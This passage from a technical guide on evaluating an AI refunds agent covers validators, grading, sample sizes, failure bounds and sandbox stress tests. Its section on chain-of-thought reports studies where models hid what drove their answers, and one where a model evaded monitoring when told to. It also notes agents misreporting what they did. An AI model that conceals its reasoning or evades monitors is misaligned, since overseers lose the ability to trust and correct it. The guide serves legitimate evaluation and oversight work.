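The validator rejects the plan, and the harness returns the reason to the model. But this works only if the shop describes the action correctly. With the refund description shown earlier, the validator would have approved the payment, because that description compares the amount with the price of the order, which is 95 dollars here.

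The other method is simulation, in which the harness carries out the plan on a copy of the database and compares the result with the goal. This can reveal effects that nobody wrote down as a rule, for example that a full refund also cancels the toaster's guarantee. However, a simulation covers only one course of events. If payments always succeed in the copy, the simulation won't show what the agent does after a timeout.

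Researchers began using validators when language models proved to be poor planners. PlanBench, a 2022 benchmark from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, tests models on problems such as restacking blocks in a given order. GPT-4 solved about a third of the block problems, but very few when the researchers replaced the familiar names with unrelated words. In 2024 Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a system in which the language model suggests a plan, external checkers test it, and the model fixes the problems they find until the plan passes. They argued that models could not reliably check their own plans, so any guarantee that a plan was correct had to come from the checkers.

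The first half of that diagnosis is out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 new problems that were far harder than PlanBench's. The new block problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most 5 in PlanBench. A validator checked every plan.

| Planner or model | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
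|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Random names don't affect a classical planner, so the drop in the right-hand column shows how much each model relies on the meaning of words. Even with random names, Gemini often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure, so its training may have helped it with those. Its results fell only slightly on the other four. The classical planners ran on a single processor core and often needed only seconds, while the models needed large clusters of specialised chips.

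Despite these results, there is still a case for an external checker, because a language model may return a plan that doesn't work where a sound planner would return none. When a problem has many requirements, a plan can meet most of them and still fail. On *PlanningBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting scored 92.35 for the average share of requirements met, but 63.17 when a plan had to meet all of them. A refund plan that gets everything right except the identity check would score well on the first measure and fail the second.

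### Required steps without a prescribed path

Testers disagree about whether to grade the path an agent takes. Anthropic's engineers warn that a grader that accepts only one exact pattern of steps will reject valid variations. An agent may look up an order twice, or ask a question the task designer didn't anticipate, and still handle the refund correctly. Auditors and safety engineers reply that some steps matter whatever the result. An agent that pays the right customer without checking her identity got the right result by luck, and may pay a stranger next time.

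In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured what graders miss when they look only at results. They ran three models on the customer service tasks of tau-bench and applied six further checks to each success, including whether the agent followed policy, described it correctly and did what it said it had done. Depending on the model and the kind of task, between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one check. When only successes that passed every check were counted, GPT-5's success rate on the retail tasks fell from 79% to 58%, and the share of tasks on which it succeeded in all four trials fell from 58% to 24%. Mistral-Large-3 had a higher success rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking before the checks were applied (68% to 61%) but a lower one afterward (16% to 27%).

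A language model applied the checks, but Cao and colleagues read all 131 affected airline trials and confirmed about 94% of its verdicts. However, the checks weigh all violations equally, so an unanswered question counts as much as a forbidden payment. Cao and colleagues also found that some tasks left out legitimate ways to help the customer, which supports Anthropic's warning.

Counting every broken rule doesn't solve the problem either, because the count mixes trivial violations with serious ones. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether agents broke instructions in runs with a perfect score on tau²-bench. In 449 of 723 violations, the agent had merely written to the user and called a tool in the same message. In 11, it had done arithmetic without the required calculator, which could lead to a wrong refund.

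Much of the dispute disappears if the shop writes rules about particular steps instead of prescribing a sequence. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) distinguishes the two formally. A sequence rule requires certain calls to happen in order. A "before" rule applies only if the later call occurs:

refund to customer c at step t ⇒ identity of c confirmed at some step t′ < t

The two kinds of rule give different verdicts on the same paths:

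| Path | Prescribed sequence of identity check, lookup, refund | Rule that a refund needs an earlier identity check |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check, lookup, refund | Accepts | Accepts |
| Identity check, lookup, second lookup, refund | Rejects | Accepts |
| Identity check, lookup, handover to staff | Rejects | Accepts |
| Identity check of customer 82, lookup, refund to customer 90 | Accepts if it compares only the names of the tools | Rejects |

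The rule lets the agent choose how it works but is stricter where it matters, because it refers to the customer as well as the tool. The shop would also prohibit a few actions, such as opening another customer's order, and require a few steps in every case, such as telling the customer the decision. An agent that does nothing breaks no "before" rule, so a separate grader still has to check the outcome.

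Where possible, the shop should make such a rule a hard limit in the payment tool. Rules about what the agent tells customers, such as not promising a refund before the payment succeeds, are harder to enforce in code and need a grader.

### What the agent's written reasoning is worth

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. This text may help explain why an agent went wrong, but it doesn't always match what the agent does. In step 5 of the failed refund, the agent wrote that it would refund the kettle, then requested a refund for the price of the whole order.

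Experiments have shown that a model's written reasoning can omit what drives its answer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answers changed. They found that models relied heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and hardly at all in others. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic placed hints in questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it said so only about a quarter of the time.

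A model's written reasoning can leave out part of what caused its answer and still help someone catch misconduct. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore distinguishes faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that produced the answer, from monitorable reasoning, which a reader can use to detect bad behaviour. There is little public evidence on faithfulness. No leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't report results systematically in its safety reports.

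Monitorability can also decline from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The accompanying documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". OpenAI bases this finding largely on tests in which it told the model to avoid detection. It also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions overall. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

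The shop may not see all of the agent's written reasoning, because some providers withhold it or supply only part, so it should base its gates on tool calls, results and the state of the database. Written reasoning is most useful for spotting possible problems. If the agent writes that it will skip the identity check because the customer is in a hurry, staff should investigate. But a sensible explanation doesn't show that the agent acted for that reason.

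Engineers can find the agent's real reason by changing one fact and running the trial again several times. If they lower the toaster's price from 55 to 20 dollars and the agent now usually requests 60 dollars instead of 95, it is refunding the whole order, whatever it writes about the kettle.

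## How many trials are needed

The shop wants its agent to complete at least 90% of requests and to pay a wrong refund less than once in 1,000. A few hundred trials can show that the agent meets the first requirement if its true completion rate is well above 90%. The second requirement takes about 3,000 trials with no wrong refunds, and the limit on disclosures, 1 in 1,000,000, would take about 3 million trials with no disclosures. These figures assume that the trials are independent, that the tasks resemble the real work and that the graders make no mistakes.

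### Succeeding once or every time

Besides pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed, testers use pass@k, the chance that at least one does. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 42% chance of passing three trials in a row (pass^k, with k = 3). Its chance of passing at least one of the three (pass@k) is 98%. Anthropic suggests pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that have to work every time.

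For a whole set of tasks, testers calculate the measure for each task and then average the results. Two agents with the same average success rate can come out very differently:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on each task | 90% on every task | 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth |
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | Almost 100% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |

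If Agent B fails only on discounted orders, the shop can send those to staff and leave the rest to the agent. Agent A can fail on any kind of request. A second attempt will usually succeed, but that doesn't help if the agent has already paid the wrong person on the first.

Testers have to estimate both measures from a limited number of trials. Putting the observed success rate into the formula for pass^k gives an estimate that is too high on average. For example, if an agent succeeds half the time on a task, its true pass^2 is 25%. Over two trials, its observed success rate will be 0%, 50% or 100%, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The average of the squared rates, weighted by those probabilities, is 37.5%.

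Better estimators count groups of trials. If c of n trials succeeded,

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. With 4 successes in 5 trials, for example, there are 10 possible groups of three, and 4 of them contain only successes. The estimate of pass^3 is therefore 40%, while the shortcut gives 51%.

These estimators need at least k trials of each task. When k is larger than the number of trials, *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) first estimates how success rates vary across tasks, then calculates pass^k from that distribution. With ten trials per task, this method's average error for pass^60 was 4.9 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the shortcut. The paper recommends the direct estimators whenever there are enough trials. Its data came from mathematics and science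 questions, so the method's accuracy may differ on agents' tasks.

### Passed, failed or undecided

An agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 trials has a score of 90%, but its true success rate could easily be 85% or 95%. A confidence interval shows this uncertainty. At the 95% level, the method produces intervals that contain the true rate in about 95% of tests. For an observed rate p̂ in n trials, the Wilson interval runs between the two values of

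( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, prefers it to the simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which can be badly wrong when the rate is close to 0 or 1. After 50 successes in 50 trials, the textbook formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if the agent could never fail. The Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%.

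Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, describes a testing tool that turns the interval into one of three verdicts. The agent passes if the whole interval meets the requirement and fails if the whole interval lies below it. Otherwise the test is undecided. For a requirement of 85%:

| Successes | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 35 of 50 | 56% to 81% | Fail |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% | Undecided |
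| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% | Undecided |
| 180 of 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

The number of trials depends mostly on how far the agent's score is above the requirement. For a requirement r, the agent passes after about

n = z² r(1 − r) / (p̂ − r)²

trials. To show a completion rate of at least 90%, the shop needs about 140 trials if the agent scores 95%, but about 865 if it scores 92%. An agent with a true rate of exactly 90% meets the requirement and will still almost never pass, so developers have to aim higher.

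This rule is stricter than requiring a score of at least 90%, which an agent with a true rate of 88% can reach by luck. In a test of 200 trials, the same agent would have to complete 189 requests to bring the lower end of its interval up to 90%, and its chance of doing so is below 1%. When the verdict is undecided, the agent stays in its current stage and the shop collects more evidence. More trials make the estimate more precise but don't make the agent more consistent, and Ortin asks testers to report this distinction.

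### Stopping a test early

A team with an undecided result might run another 50 trials, recalculate the interval, and repeat this until the agent passes. Each look at the results gives the agent another chance to pass by luck. In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated that a test with a 5% chance of a false result after one look has about a 14% chance after five equally spaced looks and 19% after ten. About half of these errors favour the agent, so an agent exactly at the requirement has a roughly 10% chance of passing within ten looks, instead of 2.5% with one, and will eventually pass if the team never stops looking.

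Ortin's own procedure recalculates an ordinary interval after every trial and stops when the interval is narrow enough. This is less risky than stopping when the agent passes, but it still pushes the average estimate up. An interval 10 percentage points wide takes 35 trials if they all succeed and about 140 if the agent scores 90%, so a lucky streak ends the test early.

Sequential tests are designed for checking the results after every trial. Abraham Wald developed the best known one, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s, and AgentAssay uses it. Suppose the shop wants to distinguish an agent that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 80% of the time, and accepts a 5% chance of failing the better agent and a 10% chance of passing the worse one.

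The test keeps a running ratio that shows how much better the results fit an agent with an 80% success rate than one with a 90% rate. The ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.1, or 2, so one failure cancels about six successes. The agent passes when the ratio drops to 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105, and fails when it reaches 0.90/0.05, or 18. An agent that succeeds in its first 20 trials therefore passes, and one that fails its first five trials fails the test.

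The test stops after about 54 trials on average for either agent, while a fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 100. If the true rate is 85%, halfway between the two chosen rates, the average is nearly 80, and individual tests can run longer than 100. The shop also must keep the two rates and error limits it chose at the start. A simpler option is to plan five looks at the results and make the test at each look five times as strict.

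Bhardwaj compared the sequential test with 100 fixed trials in three kinds of work (shopping, customer support and writing code), using four models. The sequential test stopped after 22 trials on average, which reduced the cost of a check from 29 cents to 6. But the agents succeeded in every trial, and none of the changes made them succeed less often. The experiment therefore shows how quickly the test passes an agent that always succeeds, but not how well it detects a worse one. The tasks were also short, and the average trial used between about 100 and 560 tokens, depending on the model.

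AgentAssay can also compare "fingerprints" of behaviour, such as which tools the agent used and how many steps it took. This method detected changes in 86% of cases in which the success rate showed none. A change in behaviour might be harmless, though, so the shop could use fingerprints to choose which transcripts staff read, but not to pass or fail an agent. The tool's largest reported saving, 100%, comes from analysing recordings of earlier runs, which can't show how a new version would have acted.

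### Bounding rare failures

For wrong refunds, the shop uses a failure bound. If the agent pays a wrong refund with probability p in each trial, the chance that n independent trials contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The failure bound at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n.

| Failure bound | Trials without a failure |
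|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

The shop needs 299 clean trials for its first two gates and 2,995 for the release without reviewers. The 95% confidence level means that an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher would get through 2,995 trials without a failure at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being good enough.

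A good agent can also fail this test through bad luck. If its true rate is 1 in 2,000, half of what the shop allows, it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a wrong refund. The shop can tolerate a failure or two if it plans a longer test. All three tests below establish a bound of 1 in 1,000:

| Failures allowed | Trials | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 passes |
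|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 | About 4,740 | 92% |
| 2 | About 6,290 | 97% |

The shop has to choose a row before testing starts. Suppose it plans to allow no failures, sees one, and then extends the test to 4,740 trials. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 then has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

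Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Aviation authorities expect critical systems to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule above, showing this by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on 1,000 computers running side by side.

In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that such reliability can't be measured in any feasible amount of testing. They also argued that using two separately written programs doesn't solve the problem. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours, both would fail together only about once in 10 billion hours, provided their failures are independent. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, and showing that the failures are independent would also take an infeasible amount of testing. The same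 objection applies when a second language model checks an agent's work.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year by asking what a clean record says about the future. If every failure rate is equally likely beforehand, and the agent has completed n trials without a failure, the chance that the next m trials will also be clean is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

When m = n, this probability is about one half. After 2,995 clean trials, the shop would have only a 50% chance that the next 2,995 are all clean. The chance of a full day of 20,000 requests without a wrong refund would be 13%.

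Nobody starts testing from complete ignorance. Engineers may have a proof, a simple design or years of experience with similar systems, and Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results. In 2011 Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues showed how to do this conservatively. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the worst case consistent with those beliefs.

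Suppose engineers have checked the code of the shop's lookup tool and are 90% sure that it can never return another customer's order. Suppose also that, if they are wrong, the tool would do so in 1 request in 1,000. After 2,995 clean trials, their confidence should rise to 99.4%, because a tool that leaked that often would probably have done so during the trials. But if a faulty tool would leak only once in 10,000 requests, the same trials raise their confidence only to 92.4%. In that case, nearly all of their confidence still comes from the code check, so it depends on whether the initial 90% was justified.

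Littlewood and Strigini also considered other kinds of evidence, and doubted that they could justify extreme claims. Their doubt applies more strongly to a language model than to a lookup tool, because engineers can't inspect the model's behaviour line by line. Results from an earlier version are also weak evidence, because the shop is trying to find out whether the success rate has changed since then. AgentAssay can use those results to shorten a test, and Bhardwaj shows that the error limits still hold if the rate has changed by less than half of the drop the test should detect.

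### When someone can keep trying

Most customers ask for a refund once, but a fraudster can send many messages and needs only one to work. So the relevant measure for attacks is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a trick works on average once in 1,000 attempts, someone who tries it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Attacks with several steps are harder to assess. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task. Developers divide the task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state before each milestone, and record whether the agent gets past it. In one published test from 2024, two Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones.

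Those 40 failures support very different claims, depending on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning (185 by a more exact computer calculation), but 10 if it keeps the milestones it has passed.

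The gap arises because an agent that loses its progress after a failure needs four successes in a row, while one that keeps its progress needs only four in total. In the worst case for this calculation, the record is compatible with a success rate of about 8.8% at every milestone. At that rate, the probability of four successes in a row from any given starting point is 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 17,000. The probability of four successes in total, with any number of failures in between, grows much faster with more attempts.

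The shop therefore needs to consider the harness when judging how secure the agent is. A fraudster who fails has to begin again if every conversation starts fresh. But if the harness saves the fact that he passed the identity check, he can continue from there, and the same sandbox results justify far less confidence.

Both figures depend on two assumptions that the test doesn't check. The first is that there is no other route to the goal. The second is that an agent that reaches a milestone by itself is no more likely to get past it than one that starts there from a prepared state, even with what it learned along the way. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work which found that milestone tests can underestimate how often agents complete the whole task.

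### Many trials of few tasks

Running a task again is easier than writing a new one. Suppose the shop has 150 tasks, runs each one 20 times and sees no failures. For these tasks, the 3,000 trials give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. But customers will send other requests. If 1% of all requests have some feature that always confuses the agent, a random selection of 150 tasks has a 22% chance of containing none of them, and repeating the tasks won't reveal the problem. In the worst case, the 3,000 trials count as only 150 observations for new requests, and the bound is about 2%.

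NIST's 2026 guidance distinguishes between a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and its accuracy on the broader population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) provides the statistics, using results from 22 language models. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, evaluators should say which of the two they are estimating. Estimates for the broader population have wider intervals because they include the uncertainty about which questions the benchmark happens to contain. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on similar questions in general.

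The effective sample size shows how much the repeats are worth. If the shop runs T tasks m times each, its estimate of the average success rate is about as precise as one from

n_eff = mT / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. Here ρ measures how much of the variation lies between tasks. It equals the variance of the tasks' true success rates divided by p(1 − p), where p is their average. For Agent A, which succeeds 90% of the time on every task, ρ is 0 and every repeat counts in full. For Agent B, which always succeeds or always fails on a given task, ρ is 1 and repeats add nothing.

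| ρ | Effective sample size for 150 tasks, 20 trials each |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,034 |
| 0.5 | 286 |
| 1 | 150 |

The effective sample size can't exceed T/ρ, however many times the shop repeats its tasks. With 150 tasks and a ρ of 0.5, the limit is 300.

Testers can estimate ρ from repeated trials, and it differs between kinds of work. NIST describes two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about logical arguments, on which a group of models averaged about 83%. Results on the table questions varied less between repeats of the same question and more between questions, so ρ was higher and each repeat added less information. When an agent never fails, its results don't vary, so testers can't estimate ρ from them, and the cautious choice is to assume that it equals 1.

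Small sets of tasks can leave a lot of uncertainty. With 30 competition mathematics problems and five trials of each, Tironi and colleagues calculated intervals for pass^60 and related measures that were 25 to 30 percentage points wide.

*Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to balance the number of tasks and trials against their budget. It leaves problems specific to testing agents to other documents, including a NIST draft. NIST invited comments on that draft until the end of March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

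For a fixed budget, a standard result from survey statistics gives the most efficient number of trials per task:

m = √( (cost of a new task / cost of a trial) × (1 − ρ)/ρ )

If a new task costs 20 dollars in staff time, a trial costs 20 cents and ρ is 0.5, the shop should run each task ten times. If tasks are free, as when the shop draws them from its recorded requests, it should run each one once. Repeats are still useful for measuring pass^k and finding out why a particular task fails.

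The 2% bound holds only if the 150 tasks resemble a random sample of the requests the agent will receive. When developers base tasks on one another, those tasks leave the same kinds of failure untested, so 150 variations on ten customer complaints may provide little more evidence than ten tasks would.

### Comparing two versions

When engineers change the agent, they want to know whether it has become worse. This takes more trials than checking one version against a fixed requirement, because both success rates are uncertain. If the rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of independent trials for each version is about

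n = (z₁ + z₂)² × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₁ − p₂)²

With z₁ = 1.96, the test has a 5% chance of showing a difference when there is none. With z₂ = 0.84, it has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power).

| Fall in the success rate | Trials per version |
|---|---|
| From 90% to 80% | About 200 |
| From 90% to 85% | About 680 |
| From 90% to 87% | About 1,770 |
| From 90% to 89% | About 14,700 |

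If the shop tests only for a fall, z₁ drops to 1.645 and the figure in the third row drops to about 1,395. Bhardwaj uses this one-sided test.

The shop can save more by giving both versions the same tasks. A difficult task then counts against both of them, and only the tasks on which their results differ provide information. If D is the share of such tasks, the shop needs about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × ( D − (p₁ − p₂)² ) / (p₁ − p₂)²

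tasks, with one trial per version. Suppose only the old version succeeds on 4% of tasks and only the new one on 1%. D is then 5%, and about 430 tasks are enough to detect the fall from 90% to 87%. If the two results on each task are unrelated, D is 20.4% and the formula gives 1,770 again. Pairing therefore helps most when some tasks are much harder than others.

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the new version is as good. With 50 trials per version, it would usually miss a fall from 90% to 80%. AgentAssay therefore reports a pass only if the test had enough power, and otherwise calls the result undecided. It reports a failure only if the fall is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum the team has set. This prevents alarms over trivial changes, but if the true fall equals the minimum, say 3 points, the observed fall will be smaller than 3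 points in about half of all tests. The tool will therefore miss the change about half the time, however many trials the team runs, although Bhardwaj's theorem guarantees the chosen power. The shop should set the minimum well below the smallest fall it wants to catch.

Testing many tasks separately makes a false alarm more likely. If the shop tests each of 40 tasks for a decline, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, an unchanged agent will set off at least one alarm in about 87% of comparisons. To limit these false alarms, AgentAssay uses Holm's correction, which sorts the tasks by the strength of the evidence for a decline. It compares the strongest result against a threshold of 5% divided by 40, the next against 5% divided by 39, and so on, and stops at the first result that misses its threshold.

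Even a large change in the rate of a rare failure is hard to detect by comparing two versions. If a new version doubles the rate of wrong refunds from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the shop would need about 23,500 independent trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A regression suite of 40 tasks is far too small for this. After a change that could affect refund decisions, the shop has to establish the failure bound again for the new version, with another 2,995 clean trials.

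## Running the agent in a sandbox, with faults and variations

To leave the sandbox, the refunds agent must complete 80% of its tasks and get through 299 trials without a wrong refund. These results are useful only if the sandbox resembles live use in the ways that matter. The sandbox must also confine the effects of everything the agent does, including actions nobody expected it to try.

### Building the sandbox

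The agent gets the same tools as in live use, with the same names, descriptions, limits and error messages. The lookup tool reads a test database, and emails go to a test outbox. The payment tool runs its real code, including the 100-dollar cap, but connects to a stand-in for the payment provider that only writes entries in a test ledger. If engineers tested a simplified payment tool instead, they would miss any faults in the real one.

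The shop invents customers for the sandbox and gives them the same kinds of irregularities as its real records, such as two accounts for one person or flatmates at one address. Copying the customer database would be quicker, but it would expose real people's addresses to an agent that nobody has reason to trust yet. Replacing the names may not be enough to protect them, because a staff note can identify a customer by describing her.

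A second language model plays the customer, as in tau-bench, which gives the simulated customer a persona and a goal. For the cracked kettle, the shop might tell the model that it is a busy parent who doesn't have the order number and wants a refund, not a replacement. The simulated customer can make mistakes, such as saying it has already been refunded. A good agent may then refuse to pay, and the grader will fail it. If this happens in 3% of trials, even a perfect agent scores only 97%, so staff need to read a sample of conversations and discard the spoiled trials under a rule fixed beforehand.

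The sandbox's passwords and keys work only on the test systems, so the real payment provider would reject any request that reached it. The network allows only the connections the agent needs. In FDE-Bench, the benchmark in which agents set up software on servers, Ding and colleagues give each trial its own containers, which are isolated packages of software, and delete them afterwards. The agent's outside traffic passes through a checkpoint that allows only software download sites and logs every request. The researchers designed this isolation to prevent accidental and opportunistic access, not to stop a determined attempt.

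The logs should record every tool call and network request, including blocked ones, and the agent must not be able to change them.

Before the agent runs, an ordinary script checks the isolation by attempting what the sandbox should prevent:

| The script tries to | Required result |
|---|---|
| Connect to the real payment provider | No connection |
| Log in to the live order system with a sandbox password | Rejected |
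| Email an address outside the shop | The message stays in the test outbox |
| Read files from the previous trial | Nothing there |

Each attempt must also appear in the log and set off an alarm. Engineers repeat the check after every change to the sandbox, because one wrong line in a settings file can connect a test tool to a live service.

### What realism costs

A sandbox can't match the live shop in every way, so engineers have to choose which differences to remove. A difference matters if it changes what the agent sees or what its actions lead to. The agent never sees the shop's website, so the sandbox doesn't need one. It does see tool results, and test tools tend to return correct results instantly, while live tools are sometimes slow or unavailable, or return outdated results.

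Customers are harder to imitate. Simulated ones may be too polite, too clear and too quick to give up when the agent refuses. The shop can write rude, confused and dishonest personas, but it can't know whether it has them in the right proportions. The mix of requests also differs from live use. Of the shop's first 40 tasks, 12 call for a refusal, which is probably a larger share than in live use. The sandbox completion rate is therefore not a forecast of the live rate, even if every task is realistic.

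The sandbox can supply cases that live work would take months to produce. Tuan and Sanyal generate at least two cases from each written regulation, one where the agent should apply it and one where the agent should detect a violation. If the regulation contains a number, they add cases just above and just below it. The shop would test claims made 30 and 31 days after delivery, and refunds of 99.99, 100 and 100.01 dollars.

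### The procedure for a stress test

A stress test changes the conditions around a task and measures how much performance drops. Few teams do this systematically. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7 to 8% of tests covered qualities such as security, speed and resilience, and most of those tests dealt with security. They also note that agent frameworks rarely let testers inject faults.

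1. Run each task several times without changes, to get a baseline.
2. Rephrase the request several ways, keeping every fact that affects the decision.
3. Restore the original request, then rename and reorder the fields in the tools' results and change the format of dates and amounts.
4. Restore the original fields, then make the tools time out, return errors or return incomplete data.
5. Compare each set of results with the baseline, task by task, and read the transcripts of the new failures.

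Testers who change one thing at a time can tell which change caused a failure. They also have to check that each change leaves the correct decision the same. "My kettle arrived cracked" can become "the kettle was split down one side when I opened the box", but not "my kettle is broken", because the customer might have dropped it. Changing a delivery date from 2026-04-03 to 03/04/2026 isn't fair either, because the agent can't tell whether the new date is 3 April or 4 March. Changing a price from 40 to 4000 is fair only if the new field indicates that the amount is in cents.

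Faults need a correct response too:

| Fault | What the refunds agent should do |
|---|---|
| The order lookup times out | Retry, then pass the case to staff |
| The lookup returns nothing, although the order exists | Check the order number before telling the customer anything |
| The payment tool reports too many requests | Wait and retry |
| The payment succeeds, but the confirmation is lost | Check the payment's status before paying again |

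### A stress test of the refunds agent

The shop runs its 40 tasks five times under each of four conditions, for 800 trials. In the last condition, one tool call fails in every trial. At 20 cents each, the trials cost 160 dollars, plus staff time for reading transcripts.

| Condition | Trials passed | Success rate | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 180 of 200 | 90% | 1.00 |
| Request rephrased | 166 of 200 | 83% | 0.92 |
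| Fields renamed and reordered | 178 of 200 | 89% | 0.99 |
| Tools fail | 160 of 200 | 80% | 0.89 |

The one-point drop for renamed fields could easily be chance. The seven-point drop for rephrasing is at the edge of what chance could produce in 200 independent trials, and five trials of the same task aren't fully independent. The transcripts are a better reason to take the drop seriously, because 10 of the 14 additional failures come from two tasks in which customers describe the damage without using the word "cracked" or "broken". The shop writes more tasks like these and tests the agent on them.

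In the last condition, the agent fails 40 trials. In 25 it passes the case to staff, which takes extra time but does no harm. In 9 it tells the customer that her order doesn't exist. In the other 6 it pays twice, and all 6 are among the 40 trials in which the payment succeeded but the confirmation was lost.

The payment tool should have stopped the second payment, because it allows only one refund per order. But it recorded a refund only when the confirmation arrived. Engineers can fix this by making the tool record each refund before sending the money and attach a unique number to it, so that the provider rejects a repeat. The stress test revealed a fault in a hard limit, which changing the language model would not have fixed.

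Suppose the real provider loses one confirmation in 10,000, and the shop pays 12,000 refunds a day. If the agent pays again in 6 of 40 such cases, the shop issues a double refund about every six days. If the testers had injected this fault at its natural rate, they would almost certainly not have seen it in 200 trials. Testers should therefore force the fault to find out how an agent recovers. The shop leaves these forced-fault trials out of its failure bound, because estimating the success rate in live use requires faults at their natural frequency.

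### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues applied tests like these to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures, each running from 0 to 1, where 1 is best:

| Dimension | Measure | How it is calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
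| | Choice of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average share of steps that must change to turn one run into another |
| | Use of resources | exp(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean for cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with faults ÷ baseline accuracy, at most 1 |
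| | Changed environment | The same, with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Rephrasing | The same, with reworded requests |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
| | Brier score | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
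| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs without a rule violation |
| | Severity of harm | 1 − average severity of the worst violation, counting only runs with violations |

An agent can have good calibration but poor discrimination. For example, an agent that reports 80% confidence after every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which tasks it failed. The Brier score reflects both qualities and is the only measure of predictability used in the overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability.

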